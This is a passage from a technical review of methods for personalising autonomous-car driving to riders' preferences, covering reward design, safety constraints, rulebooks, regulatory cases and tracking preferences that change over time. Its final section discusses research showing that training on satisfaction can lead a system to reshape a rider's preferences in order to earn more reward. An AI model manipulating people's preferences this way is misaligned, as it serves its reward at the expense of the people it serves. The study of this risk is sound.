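In REvolve, the LLM chooses both the terms of a reward and their numbers, although its common sense is more useful for choosing the terms. In *R*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) separate these choices by evolving the structure of the reward program and then tuning its parameters using preferences between short pieces of behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, their method designed rewards more efficiently than earlier methods, and those rewards outperformed ones written by people.

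The preferences in that work came from automatic critics rather than people. Several critics compare two pieces of behaviour and vote, and the system keeps only the high-confidence comparisons. The researchers tested robotic control, not driving, so the experiments don't show how well the method would capture what passengers want.

A rider's own choices could replace the votes. In the first program above, the clearance term reaches its maximum at a distance c, which is set to 2 metres. Suppose the rider watches one pass at 1.5 metres and another at 3 metres, and the wider pass scores 0.3 lower on smoothness (an invented value). With c = 2, the clearance scores are 0.75 and 1. The difference of 0.25 is smaller than the smoothness gap, so the program ranks the closer pass higher. With c = 4, the clearance scores are 0.375 and 0.75, and the difference of 0.375 is enough to rank the wider pass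 higher. If the rider prefers the wider pass, any c between about 2.1 and 5 metres produces a ranking that matches her choice.

Further comparisons would narrow the range. The system could rescore drives it had already recorded for each value of c, and would need to train a new policy only after settling on one. If no value fits her answers, even allowing for occasional mistakes, the program probably needs a different term, and that is when to ask the LLM to rewrite it.

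Automatic critics are cheaper than human judges, but their agreement can be misleading because they may make the same mistakes as the program if they rely on the same kind of model that wrote it. Critics that interpret "roadworks" as cones would confidently prefer a drive that avoids every cone but passes close to the digger. Taking a vote removes errors that the critics make independently, but not an error that they all make. Only someone who knows what the rider meant would notice that shared error.

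## Fitting the goal to one rider within fixed safety limits

Pooling riders' judgements, as Hazra and colleagues did, can produce a reward that suits none of them when they disagree, for example about how far to stay behind the car ahead.

### What a pooled reward learns

Suppose half the riders like a gap of 1 second to the car ahead and the other half like 3 seconds. Each rider's reward falls with the square of the distance from her favourite gap (the values are invented):

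| Gap | Reward for riders who like 1 second | Reward for riders who like 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | −4 |
| 2 seconds | −1 | −1 |
| 3 seconds | −4 | 0 |

Every rider now compares a 1-second gap with a 2-second gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, riders in the short-gap group choose 1 second 73% of the time and riders in the long-gap group choose it 5% of the time, for an average of 39%. A reward model trained without rider identities therefore learns to rank 2 seconds above 1 and, by the same calculation, above 3. The policy will keep a 2-second gap, even though it is neither group's first choice.

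The compromise depends on riders sometimes choosing against their own taste. If every reward in the table were ten times larger, they would almost never do so. Each comparison would split 50:50, and the pooled model would give all three gaps the same reward, as if riders had no preference. If 60% of these riders liked the short gap, every comparison would go 60:40 to the shorter option. The model would learn to keep a 1-second gap, and the other 40% would get the gap they like least. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because it only measures the same percentages more precisely.

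Recorded driving has a similar problem. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren et al., 2025) describes a driving dataset as a mixture of styles. A model trained on the mixture tends to reproduce the most common style and miss the rest.

Each rider gives few answers, so it is hard to learn a rider's preferences from those answers alone. Most personal systems therefore learn from many people first, then ask each new rider for a few answers of their own.

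### Drive My Way: a profile for habits and a sentence for today

*Drive My Way* treats a rider's lasting habits separately from what she wants on a particular trip. Thirty drivers answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual journeys, then drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a wheel and pedals. One network turns a driver's questionnaire answers into a list of numbers, called the *user embedding*, and another turns a stretch of driving into a second list. Training makes the two lists similar when they belong to the same driver and different when they don't, as CLIP's training does for pictures and captions.

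The policy receives the embedding as an extra input. It starts from a model that turns camera images and text into a planned path and speed, and a new component adds small changes to speed and steering. Fine-tuning rewards changes that bring the car closer to what that driver did. To make the embedding matter, the researchers also train on each scene with the embedding of the least similar driver, after scaling the target action by the ratio of the two drivers' averages. (The paper prints this ratio upside down for its purpose, probably by mistake.)

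A second round of fine-tuning teaches the policy to respond to instructions. It uses the reward

reward = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

Safety is 1 if the *time to collision* stays above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes course or speed. Efficiency is highest at a preferred speed, and comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. GPT-5 proposes the weights, threshold, speed and limits for each instruction and scenario. Caps for each style restrict its choices, and experts review them.

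All this happens before the car drives for a customer. When a rider says "I'm late for work", her words determine which of the policy's learned behaviours the car uses, and the reward does not change.

With aggressive instructions, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second and completed 67% of a set of simulated test routes. With conservative instructions, it averaged 6.2 metres per second and completed 72%. A version with fixed weights completed 71% with either kind of instruction, but its speed hardly changed between them. Varying the weights therefore seems to explain both the clearer difference in driving style and the lower completion rate with aggressive instructions.

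The effects of habits and instructions can also combine. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised one fast driver's speed from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, fell from 95 to 84. For three other drivers, the same kind of instruction lowered the score by only 1 or 2 points.

The researchers reported results for four individual drivers, two of whom had not contributed to the fine-tuning. For each driver, the car's driving fell into the same cluster as the driver's own on 10 or 11 of 12 routes. Ten evaluators rated the resemblance at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

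These are good results for imitation, but many riders, like the students in the study by Basu and colleagues, may not want a car that drives as they do. The questionnaire also asks for demographic information, so a new rider may get a style based on people whose answers resemble hers. *Drive My Way* does not describe a way for her to correct that style, or to update it if her habits change.

### RESPOND: corrections that apply only when risk is low

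*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) stores a rider's corrections as rules. The car drives in Highway-env, where once per second an LLM chooses an action such as accelerating or changing lanes. Before each choice, the system calculates a risk level between 0 and 1 from the vehicles in front and behind.

At 0.75 or above, the system reuses an action that worked in an identical situation, or applies safety rules that limit the LLM's options. If the system has no relevant memory, the LLM chooses a cautious action based only on the risk values. Below 0.75, the rider's rules take priority.

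To create a rule, the rider looks at the action the system proposes and a summary of the risks around the car. If she would rather accelerate, the system might store "if the risk in front is below 0.6, accelerate". Adding this rule changes neither a reward nor a neural network, and she can read it. The researchers created a "Sporty" profile from one session of 20 decisions.

The Sporty car averaged 19.4 metres per second, compared with 16.9 for the standard car, but the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 80%. RESPOND's success rates are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per setting. If so, the Sporty car crashed in four runs and the standard car in none, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

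Chen and colleagues say the threshold stops personal preferences from overriding safety-critical responses. That may be true of each decision separately, but a decision made at low risk can lead to high risk. If the car accelerates when the risk is 0.5, the risk may reach 0.9 a few seconds later, and the safety rules would then take over with more speed and less room than the standard car would have had. A better check would predict the risk after the rider's preferred action and reject the action if that risk were too high.

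### One policy for many sets of weights

Changing the weights of a reward normally means training a new policy. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) avoid this by making the weights an input to the policy. The policy receives four weights, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, along with the camera view, the car's motion, the speed limit and the next point on the route.

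During training in CARLA, each drive begins with a random set of preference weights. The system also reuses stored drives with other weights, so one drive can help train the policy for several preferences. A *core reward* for progress, keeping in lane, obeying the speed limit and avoiding collisions stays the same throughout. After training, a rider could move a slider to change the weights, and the policy would respond at the next time step.

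The weights clearly changed how the car drove. In a right turn at a T-junction, it reached 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed, but averaged about 2 with all the weight on comfort. Its peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with 0.9 with all of it on comfort.

The underlying driving was much weaker. The car completed an average of 57% of its route across seven test scenarios and 540 sets of weights. The researchers did not require it to obey traffic lights. The computer chose every set of weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could find a setting they liked.

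Preference comparisons or QuickLAP's updates could replace sliders for setting the weights, which would let a learned policy respond to quick revisions without a planner. Nobody seems to have tested this combination in driving, and it would be limited to the four objectives the policy was trained on.

### TrajHF: tuning the policy to a style

TrajHF, a system by Li and colleagues, starts with a *diffusion model*, which generates a path by removing noise from random numbers in small steps. The model learned from up to 6 million samples of recorded driving and plans 4 seconds ahead.

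To find moments when style matters, the researchers looked at cases where drivers had taken over from the car, with labels such as "too conservative". They then searched a larger collection of driving for similar scenes, which produced 4,489 clips of "aggressive" human driving. For each training scene, the model generates eight paths and scores them by their distance from the path the human took. Fine-tuning makes the better-scoring paths more likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The score measures only distance, so people's preferences affect training through the choice of clips.

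Five professional annotators then compared paths from the original and tuned models in 199 scenes without knowing which was which. They judged that the tuned model matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original did in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a version tuned by ordinary imitation.

That measure counts ties as successes, so a model identical to the original could score 100%. The original matched the style better in about a quarter of cases, even though the researchers had selected scenes where it did badly.

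On ordinary driving clips, the tuned model's average path was closer to the human's than before, but the best of its several paths was further away. Tuning had made its plans less varied. The comparisons also used planned paths that no car drove, so they can't show whether the more aggressive plans would cause more crashes. The system's high score on NavSim, a public driving benchmark, appears to come from the model before preference tuning, so it is weak evidence about that risk.

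TrajHF learns a style that many drivers share, so adapting it to a rider who wants to overtake briskly but brake gently would require suitable clips and another round of tuning.

### What changes in each method

| Method | What people supply | What changes | Work for a new rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drive My Way* | Questionnaire, recorded driving and instructions | Reward during training, then inputs to the policy | Questionnaire |
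| Chen and colleagues | Corrections to proposed actions | Rules that guide the choice of action | About 20 decisions |
| Surmann and colleagues | Four weights | Reward weights during training, then inputs to the policy | Setting the weights |
| Li and colleagues | Takeovers and clips of a driving style | The policy itself | New tuning for a new style |

None of these systems uses a rider's feedback to revise its reward during a drive. *Drive My Way* and the policy of Surmann and colleagues train under several versions of a reward and later select a behaviour. RESPOND and TrajHF change the car's behaviour more directly.

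This affects what an outsider can check. A regulator could read RESPOND's rule about accelerating or look up a rider's weight on speed. But the numbers in a user embedding have no individual meaning, and a tuned network is no easier to read, so for those the regulator would have to test how the car drives.

### Weights that a preference can outbid

The reward in *Drive My Way* adds safety to other terms, so a large enough gain in those terms can offset a loss of safety. Suppose the car can follow closely or hang back, with equal comfort either way. The values in this example are invented, and the safety and efficiency weights add up to 1.

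| | Safety | Efficiency | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Hang back | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, hanging back wins. Once the efficiency weight rises above 0.625, following closely wins, even though it fails the safety test.

With a *constraint*, the system first removes every option that fails the test, then chooses the best of those left. Following closely is no longer an option, so the rider can raise the efficiency weight as far as she likes without changing the result.

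Even a very large penalty is a weight that the policy can trade against other rewards. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points and an aggressive manoeuvre has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The expected penalty is 0.1 points, so a manoeuvre that gains 0.2 points in efficiency still increases the expected reward. A constraint could instead reject any manoeuvre with a crash risk above 1 in a million. Surmann and colleagues' core reward has the same weakness as a large penalty. Riders can't change its weight, but the policy can still give up some of it for a style reward.

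Constraints also fail if the rider can change the limit. In *Drive My Way*, aggressive instructions lower the time-to-collision threshold. If following closely leaves 2.5 seconds, it fails a 3-second threshold but passes a 2-second one, so an aggressive instruction can make the same manoeuvre count as safe. The caps and expert review restrict how far the threshold can fall, but a fixed safety limit would need a minimum that no instruction could change.

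A constraint is also only as reliable as the predictions it uses. If the car doesn't detect a cyclist, it can follow its rule about cyclists and still hit her.

### Rules in order of priority

Sometimes every option breaks a constraint. The car may be too close to an obstacle to stop, with a solid line beside it. A system that only removes options that break constraints would have none left.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by ranking rules. Each rule measures how badly a possible drive breaks it, with 0 meaning the drive complies. A speed rule might multiply the time spent over the limit by the largest excess. A rule against harming people might measure the energy transferred to their bodies in a collision, so that the car still slows as much as it can when a crash is unavoidable.

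When the rules form a single ranked list, the system compares options on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if the options tie. For example, a rule against collisions ranks above one against crossing a solid line, so the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle.

A rider's preference can go at the bottom of the list. Suppose the main rule requires at least 1 metre between the car and any worker, and the rider wants as little swerving as possible:

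| Distance from worker | Metres short of the limit | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.5 | Least |
| 1.5 metres | 0 | Moderate |
| 3 metres | 0 | Most |

The main rule eliminates the pass at 0.5 metres. The other two passes tie on that rule, so the rider's preference decides between them, and the car passes at 1.5 metres. The car would not pass at 0.5 metres however much she disliked swerving.

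Censi and colleagues prove that adding a lowest-priority rule never reverses a strict ranking set by the existing rules. They also allow engineers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. A rider could then trade smoothness against travel time while the safety rules kept priority over both.

How a rule measures violations determines how much choice the rider has. If the main rule counted every centimetre short of 5 metres as a violation, the pass at 3 metres would rank above one at 2.99 metres however sharply it made the car swerve, and the rider's preferences would almost never affect the result. To give her a choice, the rule has to treat all distances that are good enough as equal.

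Censi and colleagues suggest using data to learn the limits of acceptable driving, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle, so that the car can adapt to local driving. They argue that this can never compromise safety, even with malicious data, because the safety rules keep the highest priority. That claim seems too strong. If the data lowered the minimum distance from 1 metre to 30 centimetres, the rule against collisions would still have priority, but a small error in predicting a worker's movement could cause a collision.

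The nuTonomy cars described in the paper use a planner that can search for the path that best follows the rules, but a policy trained on a summed reward has no list of rules to follow. Engineers could get part of the benefit by having the policy propose several paths and using a rulebook to choose among them.

### Putting a physical limit under the rider's choice

For the distance to the car ahead, engineers can calculate a minimum from braking. Suppose both cars travel at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second. The car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the rider's car can brake at 7 after a delay of half a second. To avoid a collision if the front car suddenly stops, the rider's car needs

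minimum gap = 25 × 0.5 + 25²/(2 × 7) − 25²/(2 × 8) = 18.1 metres

The first term is the distance covered during the delay. The second and third are the braking distances of the rider's car and the car ahead. At this speed, the car covers 18.1 metres in 0.72 seconds, so a rider who prefers a 1-second gap and one who prefers a 3-second gap can both have it within the safety limit.

On a wet road, the braking rates might fall to 5 m/s² for the front car and 4 m/s² for the rider's. The minimum gap then rises to 28.1 metres, or 1.13 seconds, so the rider who prefers 1 second gets a slightly longer gap. Her stored preference doesn't need to change, because it applies again when the road dries.

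The calculation needs no human ratings, but people still choose its assumptions. The minimum gap increases if they assume the car ahead can brake harder and decreases if they assume a shorter delay.

RESPOND also uses physics to limit personal choice. It calculates risk values with a *driver risk field*, which models a zone of danger around each vehicle and measures how much the zones overlap. The researchers tested the system without a personal profile on 53 dangerous cut-ins recorded on German motorways. Experts judged RESPOND's choice safer than the human driver's in 85% of cases. When the LLM did not receive the risk values, the figure was 73%.

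This supports giving an LLM physical measurements, but no car carried out the choices. The risk calculation also works mainly from the front point of each vehicle, so it can underestimate the danger beside a long lorry. A system that lets a rider's preferences decide whenever the calculated risk is low would wrongly let them decide wherever the calculation misses a danger.

### Other people with a claim

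A rider who chooses a short following distance also chooses it for the people in the car ahead, who share the risk but save no time. The same applies to a cyclist when a rider asks the car to pass quickly. Neither the cyclist nor the people in the car ahead can give the system feedback.

The company that operates the car also has interests, since it may pay for crashes, repairs and worn brakes and must answer to regulators. These interests often favour caution, but they aren't the same as the public's. In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car that cannot stop must either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives more weight to crashes in which the car is at fault, so the car hits the object.

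That seems reasonable here, but a rule based on fault could also lead the car into a more harmful crash for which someone else was legally responsible. Ordering the rules is therefore an ethical and political decision, and a private company has a reason to settle it in its own favour. Censi and colleagues say the priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discussion.

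The law settles some of these questions. A speed limit applies whatever the rider prefers, although a rulebook could allow the car to break it briefly to avoid hitting someone. The law gives less guidance on how sharply to brake or how much extra room to leave beside roadworks, so riders could reasonably have more choice there.

### Tesla's "Mad Max" profile

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025, Tesla added a driving profile called Mad Max. According to the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the profile has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile.

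Tesla's Mad Max mode raises the same question about how far a rider's choice should go, although it is a preset and doesn't learn from her feedback. Some drivers said on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit (Claims Journal, 2025). On 24 October, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said that it was asking Tesla for information and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, Tesla had reposted a message describing the mode accelerating and weaving through traffic.

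NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas. Its December letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), cites 62 complaints. The alleged violations include running red lights, entering opposing lanes and driving straight from turn-only lanes. Speeding isn't among them, so the investigation shouldn't be read as a ruling on Mad Max.

Tesla's deadline to respond was extended to 23 February 2026, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The investigation into red lights was still open in March, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). By then NHTSA had escalated a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility. The agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion about Mad Max by mid-October 2026.

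Speed has since come up in a different Tesla service, its robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported on 12 October that the agency was reviewing a petition claiming that the cars speed in active school zones. NHTSA put the number of affected vehicles at about 1,000. The review doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

NHTSA's statement about the person behind the wheel applies clearly when a driver is supervising, but not when a taxi has nobody at the wheel. If a passenger in such a taxi could select a fast profile, she would influence the risk without being able to brake, and the company would have to decide which profiles to offer.

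### How much the rider should decide

The best argument for personal settings is that a single setting also imposes somebody's taste. In the following-distance example, the pooled reward gave everyone a 2-second gap even though both groups' choices could be safe on a dry road. Riders also have information the system lacks, such as whether they feel sick or are late for a flight. If they dislike the car's driving enough, they may turn off the automation and drive themselves, which could be more dangerous than allowing a slightly shorter gap.

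Faster personal styles came with more failures in simulation, which is evidence against giving riders a wide choice of style. RESPOND's Sporty profile had more collisions, and aggressive instructions lowered the success rate in *Drive My Way*. These results come from experimental systems and might not carry over to better ones, but they don't support the claim that a preference is harmless because other parts of the system handle safety.

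Commercial pressure could make matters worse. A company that wants satisfied customers may treat "too conservative" as a complaint to fix, while a cyclist who felt unsafe leaves no rating. If the company learns its safety limits from customer feedback, the people most at risk have no influence on those limits.

A sensible division would give riders the most control over things that mainly affect them, such as how gently the car corners. Riders could ask the car to keep more than the minimum distance from other people, but never less, and public authorities could set that minimum. The case for letting riders choose speeds above the legal limit is weak, since saving a few minutes doesn't entitle them to put others at greater risk.

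Even a request for extra caution can affect other people. If a rider wants to keep well clear of roadworks, the car may cross the centre line towards oncoming traffic. The car should check that there is room before using her preference to set the distance.

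## Following preferences that change over time

Suppose that for six months the rider has asked for wide, gentle passes at roadworks, and her answers to comparison questions have matched that request. Then she compares two clips and picks the closer, quicker pass. If the system ignores this answer, it may keep driving in a way she no longer likes, but if it follows the answer, it may discard six months of evidence because she tapped the wrong clip.

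### Four reasons for a surprising answer

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it | What to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | She barely looked at the clips | Later answers return to the old pattern | Nothing |
| Missing context | She is late for work, or has no child aboard today | The surprises recur in the same circumstances and stop outside them | The reward, by adding the context |
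| Preference change | She now finds wide passes tedious | The surprises continue on all kinds of trips | The weight |
| Misread word | She once said "give them room", meaning the workers, and the system took it to mean the cones | She wants room only when workers are present | The reading of the remark, and every revision based on it |

Asking again is the easiest way to check whether a surprising answer is noise. Suppose a rider has a 90% chance of choosing the wider pass under the current reward, but a 90% chance of choosing the closer one if her taste has changed. If the system starts with a 1% probability that her taste has changed, one choice of the closer pass raises it to 8%, two in a row to 45%, and three to 88%.

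That calculation treats each answer as separate evidence. If all three answers came on Monday mornings, when the passenger is late, they mostly show what she likes on Monday mornings. The system also needs answers from trips when she isn't rushed before it can tell whether her preferences have changed or it has failed to account for the context.

Real drivers seem to have preferences tied to circumstances that a general reward would miss. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) describe earlier recordings of people using a system that sets the car's speed from map data. Individual drivers kept intervening at a few bends on their commutes but left the system alone at similar bends, so a reward with a single weight on cornering speed would make them look inconsistent.

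Some context builds up during the ride. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, simulate a passenger called Bob with this mood score:

mood = speed − 2 × forward acceleration − 3 × sideways acceleration − 4 × motion sickness

The formula ignores the direction of each acceleration and uses a sickness score from 0 to 10. If Bob's sickness rises from 0 to 2, his mood falls by 8 points, as much as if the car had slowed by 8 metres per second. A system that did not track sickness would record him marking down a manoeuvre that he had accepted half an hour earlier. Mo and colleagues predict the sickness and give it its own weight, so Bob's preferences can stay fixed while his reactions change. Passengers' average mood improved in seven of nine test scenarios, but all the passengers were simulated with formulas like this one. The method also assumes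 that preferences stay the same throughout learning. Mo and colleagues say that it would need a model of the change, or a way to discount old comparisons, to handle changing preferences.

The scene can sometimes reveal that a word is wrong. One participant in the QuickLAP driving study said "coin" instead of "cone", and Abi Nader and colleagues report that the LLM recovered the right word because the scene contained a cone and no coin. "Give them room" is harder to interpret at a site with both cones and workers, since "them" could mean either.

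Asking the rider directly can save weeks of waiting for evidence. "Is that just for today?" distinguishes a temporary need, such as running late, from a lasting change in preference, and "Did you mean the workers or the cones?" clears up a misreading of her feedback. However, the rider may not know whether her preferences have changed, and few people want to be questioned after every odd answer.

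A person's numerical ratings can change because her scoring standard has shifted, even if her preferences have not. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a general method for training agents from live scores, compares scores only within windows of about five seconds, when the standard should be fairly steady. It also treats differences below 5% of the scoring range as no preference. If a rider's ratings fall from 8 to 6 over a month, she may just have become a stricter judge. Comparing rides from the same day avoids mistaking this for a change in taste.

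### A filter for a weight that drifts

When a preference can change gradually, the system needs a rule for how much old answers still count. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, supplies one. For a single reward weight, it stores an estimate m and a variance P, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The true weight may move between observations, so the filter first adds a *drift variance*, q:

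P⁻ = P + q

It then takes an observation y, whose noise has variance r, and updates both numbers:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r)

new m = m + K × (y − m)

new P = (1 − K) × P⁻

The *gain*, K, is the fraction of the difference between the measured and predicted weights that the filter adds to its estimate. A comparison or a steering input doesn't measure a weight directly, so a real system would need to approximate these formulas.

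Suppose r = 1 and the true weight is constant for 20 observations, then jumps by 1 unit. A learner that assumes fixed preferences has q = 0. With a flat prior, its estimate is the plain average of all observations so far. Ten observations after the jump, only 10 of the 30 reflect the new preference, so the estimate has moved a third of the way to the new value.

With q = 0.05, the gain settles at 0.2, so each observation closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten observations, the gap is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its original size.

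| | Fixed preferences (q = 0) | Drifting preferences (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at the first observation after the jump | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Change covered after 10 observations | 33% | 89% |
| Standard deviation of the estimate before the jump | 0.22 | 0.45 |

However, the drifting learner's estimate is noisier. The figure of 0.45 includes an allowance for drift that may not be happening. If the preference is fixed, the drifting learner's error has a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is still 1.5 times the other learner's.

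The right value of q isn't known in advance, but recent answers give some guidance. Noise scatters answers on both sides of the estimate, so several in a row on the same side suggest that the person's preferences have changed. That is a reason to raise q, at least for a while.

People's corrections also contain systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Schwager and colleagues note that drivers intervene late and then overcorrect. Their algorithm therefore starts the driver's speed change earlier along the road, by at most three seconds of driving, and then sets the next speed halfway between the car's old speed and the driver's.

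Taking the midpoint is the same as using a fixed gain of 0.5. If the car takes a bend at 50 km/h and the driver speeds up to 60, the next drive uses 55. If the driver speeds up to 60 again, the speed rises to 57.5. A Kalman filter with r = 1 would settle at that gain only if q were 0.5, ten times the value in the example. The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with 43 people, who drove the same route repeatedly. Drivers intervened significantly less and were significantly more satisfied than with the original system. On an ordinary commute, however, one hurried morning would also move the profile halfway toward that morning's driving.

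### QuickLAP's gain never shrinks

Abi Nader and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same within an episode. Under that assumption, the gain should fall as evidence accumulates. But QuickLAP carries forward only the weights, not how much evidence supports them, and it recalculates the prior variance at each correction from the mask of relevant features.

With the constants from the earlier cone example, a remark interpreted with a confidence of 0.9 moves a relevant weight by about 91% of the shift the LLM proposes, before adding the effect of steering. This percentage is the same for the first correction and the fiftieth. The paper calls the update "Kalman-style", and with these values it behaves like a Kalman filter with a drift variance of about 1 between corrections, as if the rider's preferences could change substantially in that time.

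This works well enough in a short session, where a quick response matters most. The LLM also receives the current weights, so it should propose smaller shifts as the weights approach the right values. Over several months, though, even fifty consistent corrections would not protect a weight from one misread remark.

A modest change would be to store a variance for each weight, reduce it after each correction, and add drift variance before the next. The mask could still determine which weights a remark may move. Abi Nader and colleagues did not test this version, and it might make the car slower to respond to a rider who really has changed her mind.

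### Tests on language-model agents

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested sudden changes in preference directly, but with language-model agents and simulated users instead of cars and riders. Their agent keeps written notes about each user. It can ask a question before acting, and the user can correct it afterwards.

One of their examples distinguishes a preference that depends on context from one that has changed over time. Kate's favourite drink is Coke, so the agent brings her one when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. The agent should add this as an exception and keep its original note about Coke. On a later day the agent brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee, so the note about tea is out of date.

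The experiment used 40 simulated users for household tasks and 20 for shopping. Halfway through, each user's preferences changed. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the agent completed correctly after learning the original preferences and again after it had a chance to learn the changed ones.

| | Household: original | Household: changed | Shopping: original | Shopping: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
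| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions before acting ended up worse than one with no memory. Its notes seemed to make clear what the user wanted, so it stopped asking. Liang and colleagues conclude that relying on questions alone is brittle when preferences change. The shopping results support this less strongly, since the same agent scored 56.0%, about twice the score of the agent without memory.

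They also prove that an agent that updates its notes after the first error needs to make at most one mistake each time a preference changes. The proof relies on corrections that reveal the right action. Updating fully after one error means using a gain of 1. Answers in driving comparisons are noisy, so with that gain every slip by the rider would rewrite her profile.

A system may also stop collecting the evidence it needs. In *PREFER* (2026), a program that summarises reviews had to follow a simulated reader whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. Two versions lagged behind the change, but the one that chose its material partly at random recovered better. Similarly, a car that always keeps a 3-second gap never learns that the rider would now prefer 2. It could occasionally vary the gap slightly, within the safety limits, and observe how the rider reacts.

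### What to keep on record

A variance shows how firmly to hold a weight, but not where the weight came from. For that, the system needs to keep an entry for every revision, such as this invented one:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Utterance | "Give them room", while steering left |
| Context | 14 March, wet road, cones and workers, child aboard |
| Revision | Weight on distance to cones raised from 1.0 to 1.9; "them" read as the cones |
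| Support | One remark and one correction; four later choices agree and one disagrees |

If the rider later explains that she meant the workers, the system can find this entry, reverse the revision and recalculate any later revisions based on it. With only the final weights, it would have to start again or rely on new corrections to cancel the mistake. If the recorded context shows that a child was aboard every time she asked for more room, the system should check whether she also wants it when she rides alone.

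Liang and colleagues' agent keeps less information. When a new note is similar enough to an old one, an LLM merges them and replaces the old text. This limits near-duplicates, but once "likes Coke" has become "likes Sprite", the agent has no record of whether one remark or fifty supported the original preference.

Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review without new experiments, that a car's memory should keep records of serious failures and corrections but update outdated expectations. Software updates can make an entry outdated even if the rider's preferences haven't changed. For example, a request to brake earlier may have been a complaint about how the old software braked, so the entry should include the software version.

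A system can keep an old estimate of a preference while becoming less certain of it over time. Suppose the rider's preferred gap on snow has a variance of 0.1 in March, and the system adds 0.002 per day. By November, 240 days later, the variance is 0.58. The car still starts the winter with last year's gap, but the first correction on snow has a gain of 0.37 instead of 0.09. A rule that dropped all but the last hundred answers might have erased her winter preferences during the summer.

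Such a record also shows where she goes and who travels with her. She should be able to delete entries, though the system can't reprocess a remark once it is deleted.

### When the car changes what the rider likes

A rider's preferences may change because of how the car drives. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this by letting the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. If altering it leads to higher rewards later, training will favour actions that do so, even if nobody programmed the system to manipulate people.

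Suppose a rider scores a gentle ride 5 and a brisk ride 2. After ten brisk rides she gets used to them, and from then on she scores a brisk ride 8 and a gentle one 3. The totals over 100 rides depend on which of her preferences do the scoring:

| Preferences used to score each ride | Always gentle | Always brisk |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 500 | 200 |
| Hers at the time of the ride | 500 | 740 |
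| Hers at the end | 500 | 800 |

If the company trains for satisfaction at the time of each ride, the brisk style scores higher once the horizon is longer than 20 rides, even though she dislikes the first ten. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences. If the long-run average reward after the person's preferences change is higher than the best available without the change, influencing the person yields more reward over a long enough horizon.

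Using her past preferences would keep the car gentle, as she asked. But it would also hold her to that request if she came to enjoy brisk driving for reasons of her own, such as riding with a friend. Using her later preferences gives the system even more freedom to change her, since she would judge those first ten rides by the preferences they gave her.

A system that considers only the next ride would choose the gentle style, by 5 to 2. Carroll and colleagues warn that short horizons can encourage other kinds of influence because they hide delayed costs. Their example is clickbait, which attracts users now and loses their trust later. An exciting ride that leaves the passenger queasy an hour later would appeal in the same way.

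The most attractive candidate may be her reflective preference, meaning what she would want after trying both styles and understanding the risks. Someone still has to decide how much experience and information is enough, and a company that sells brisk driving has a commercial interest in the answer. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or be so cautious that the system often did nothing.

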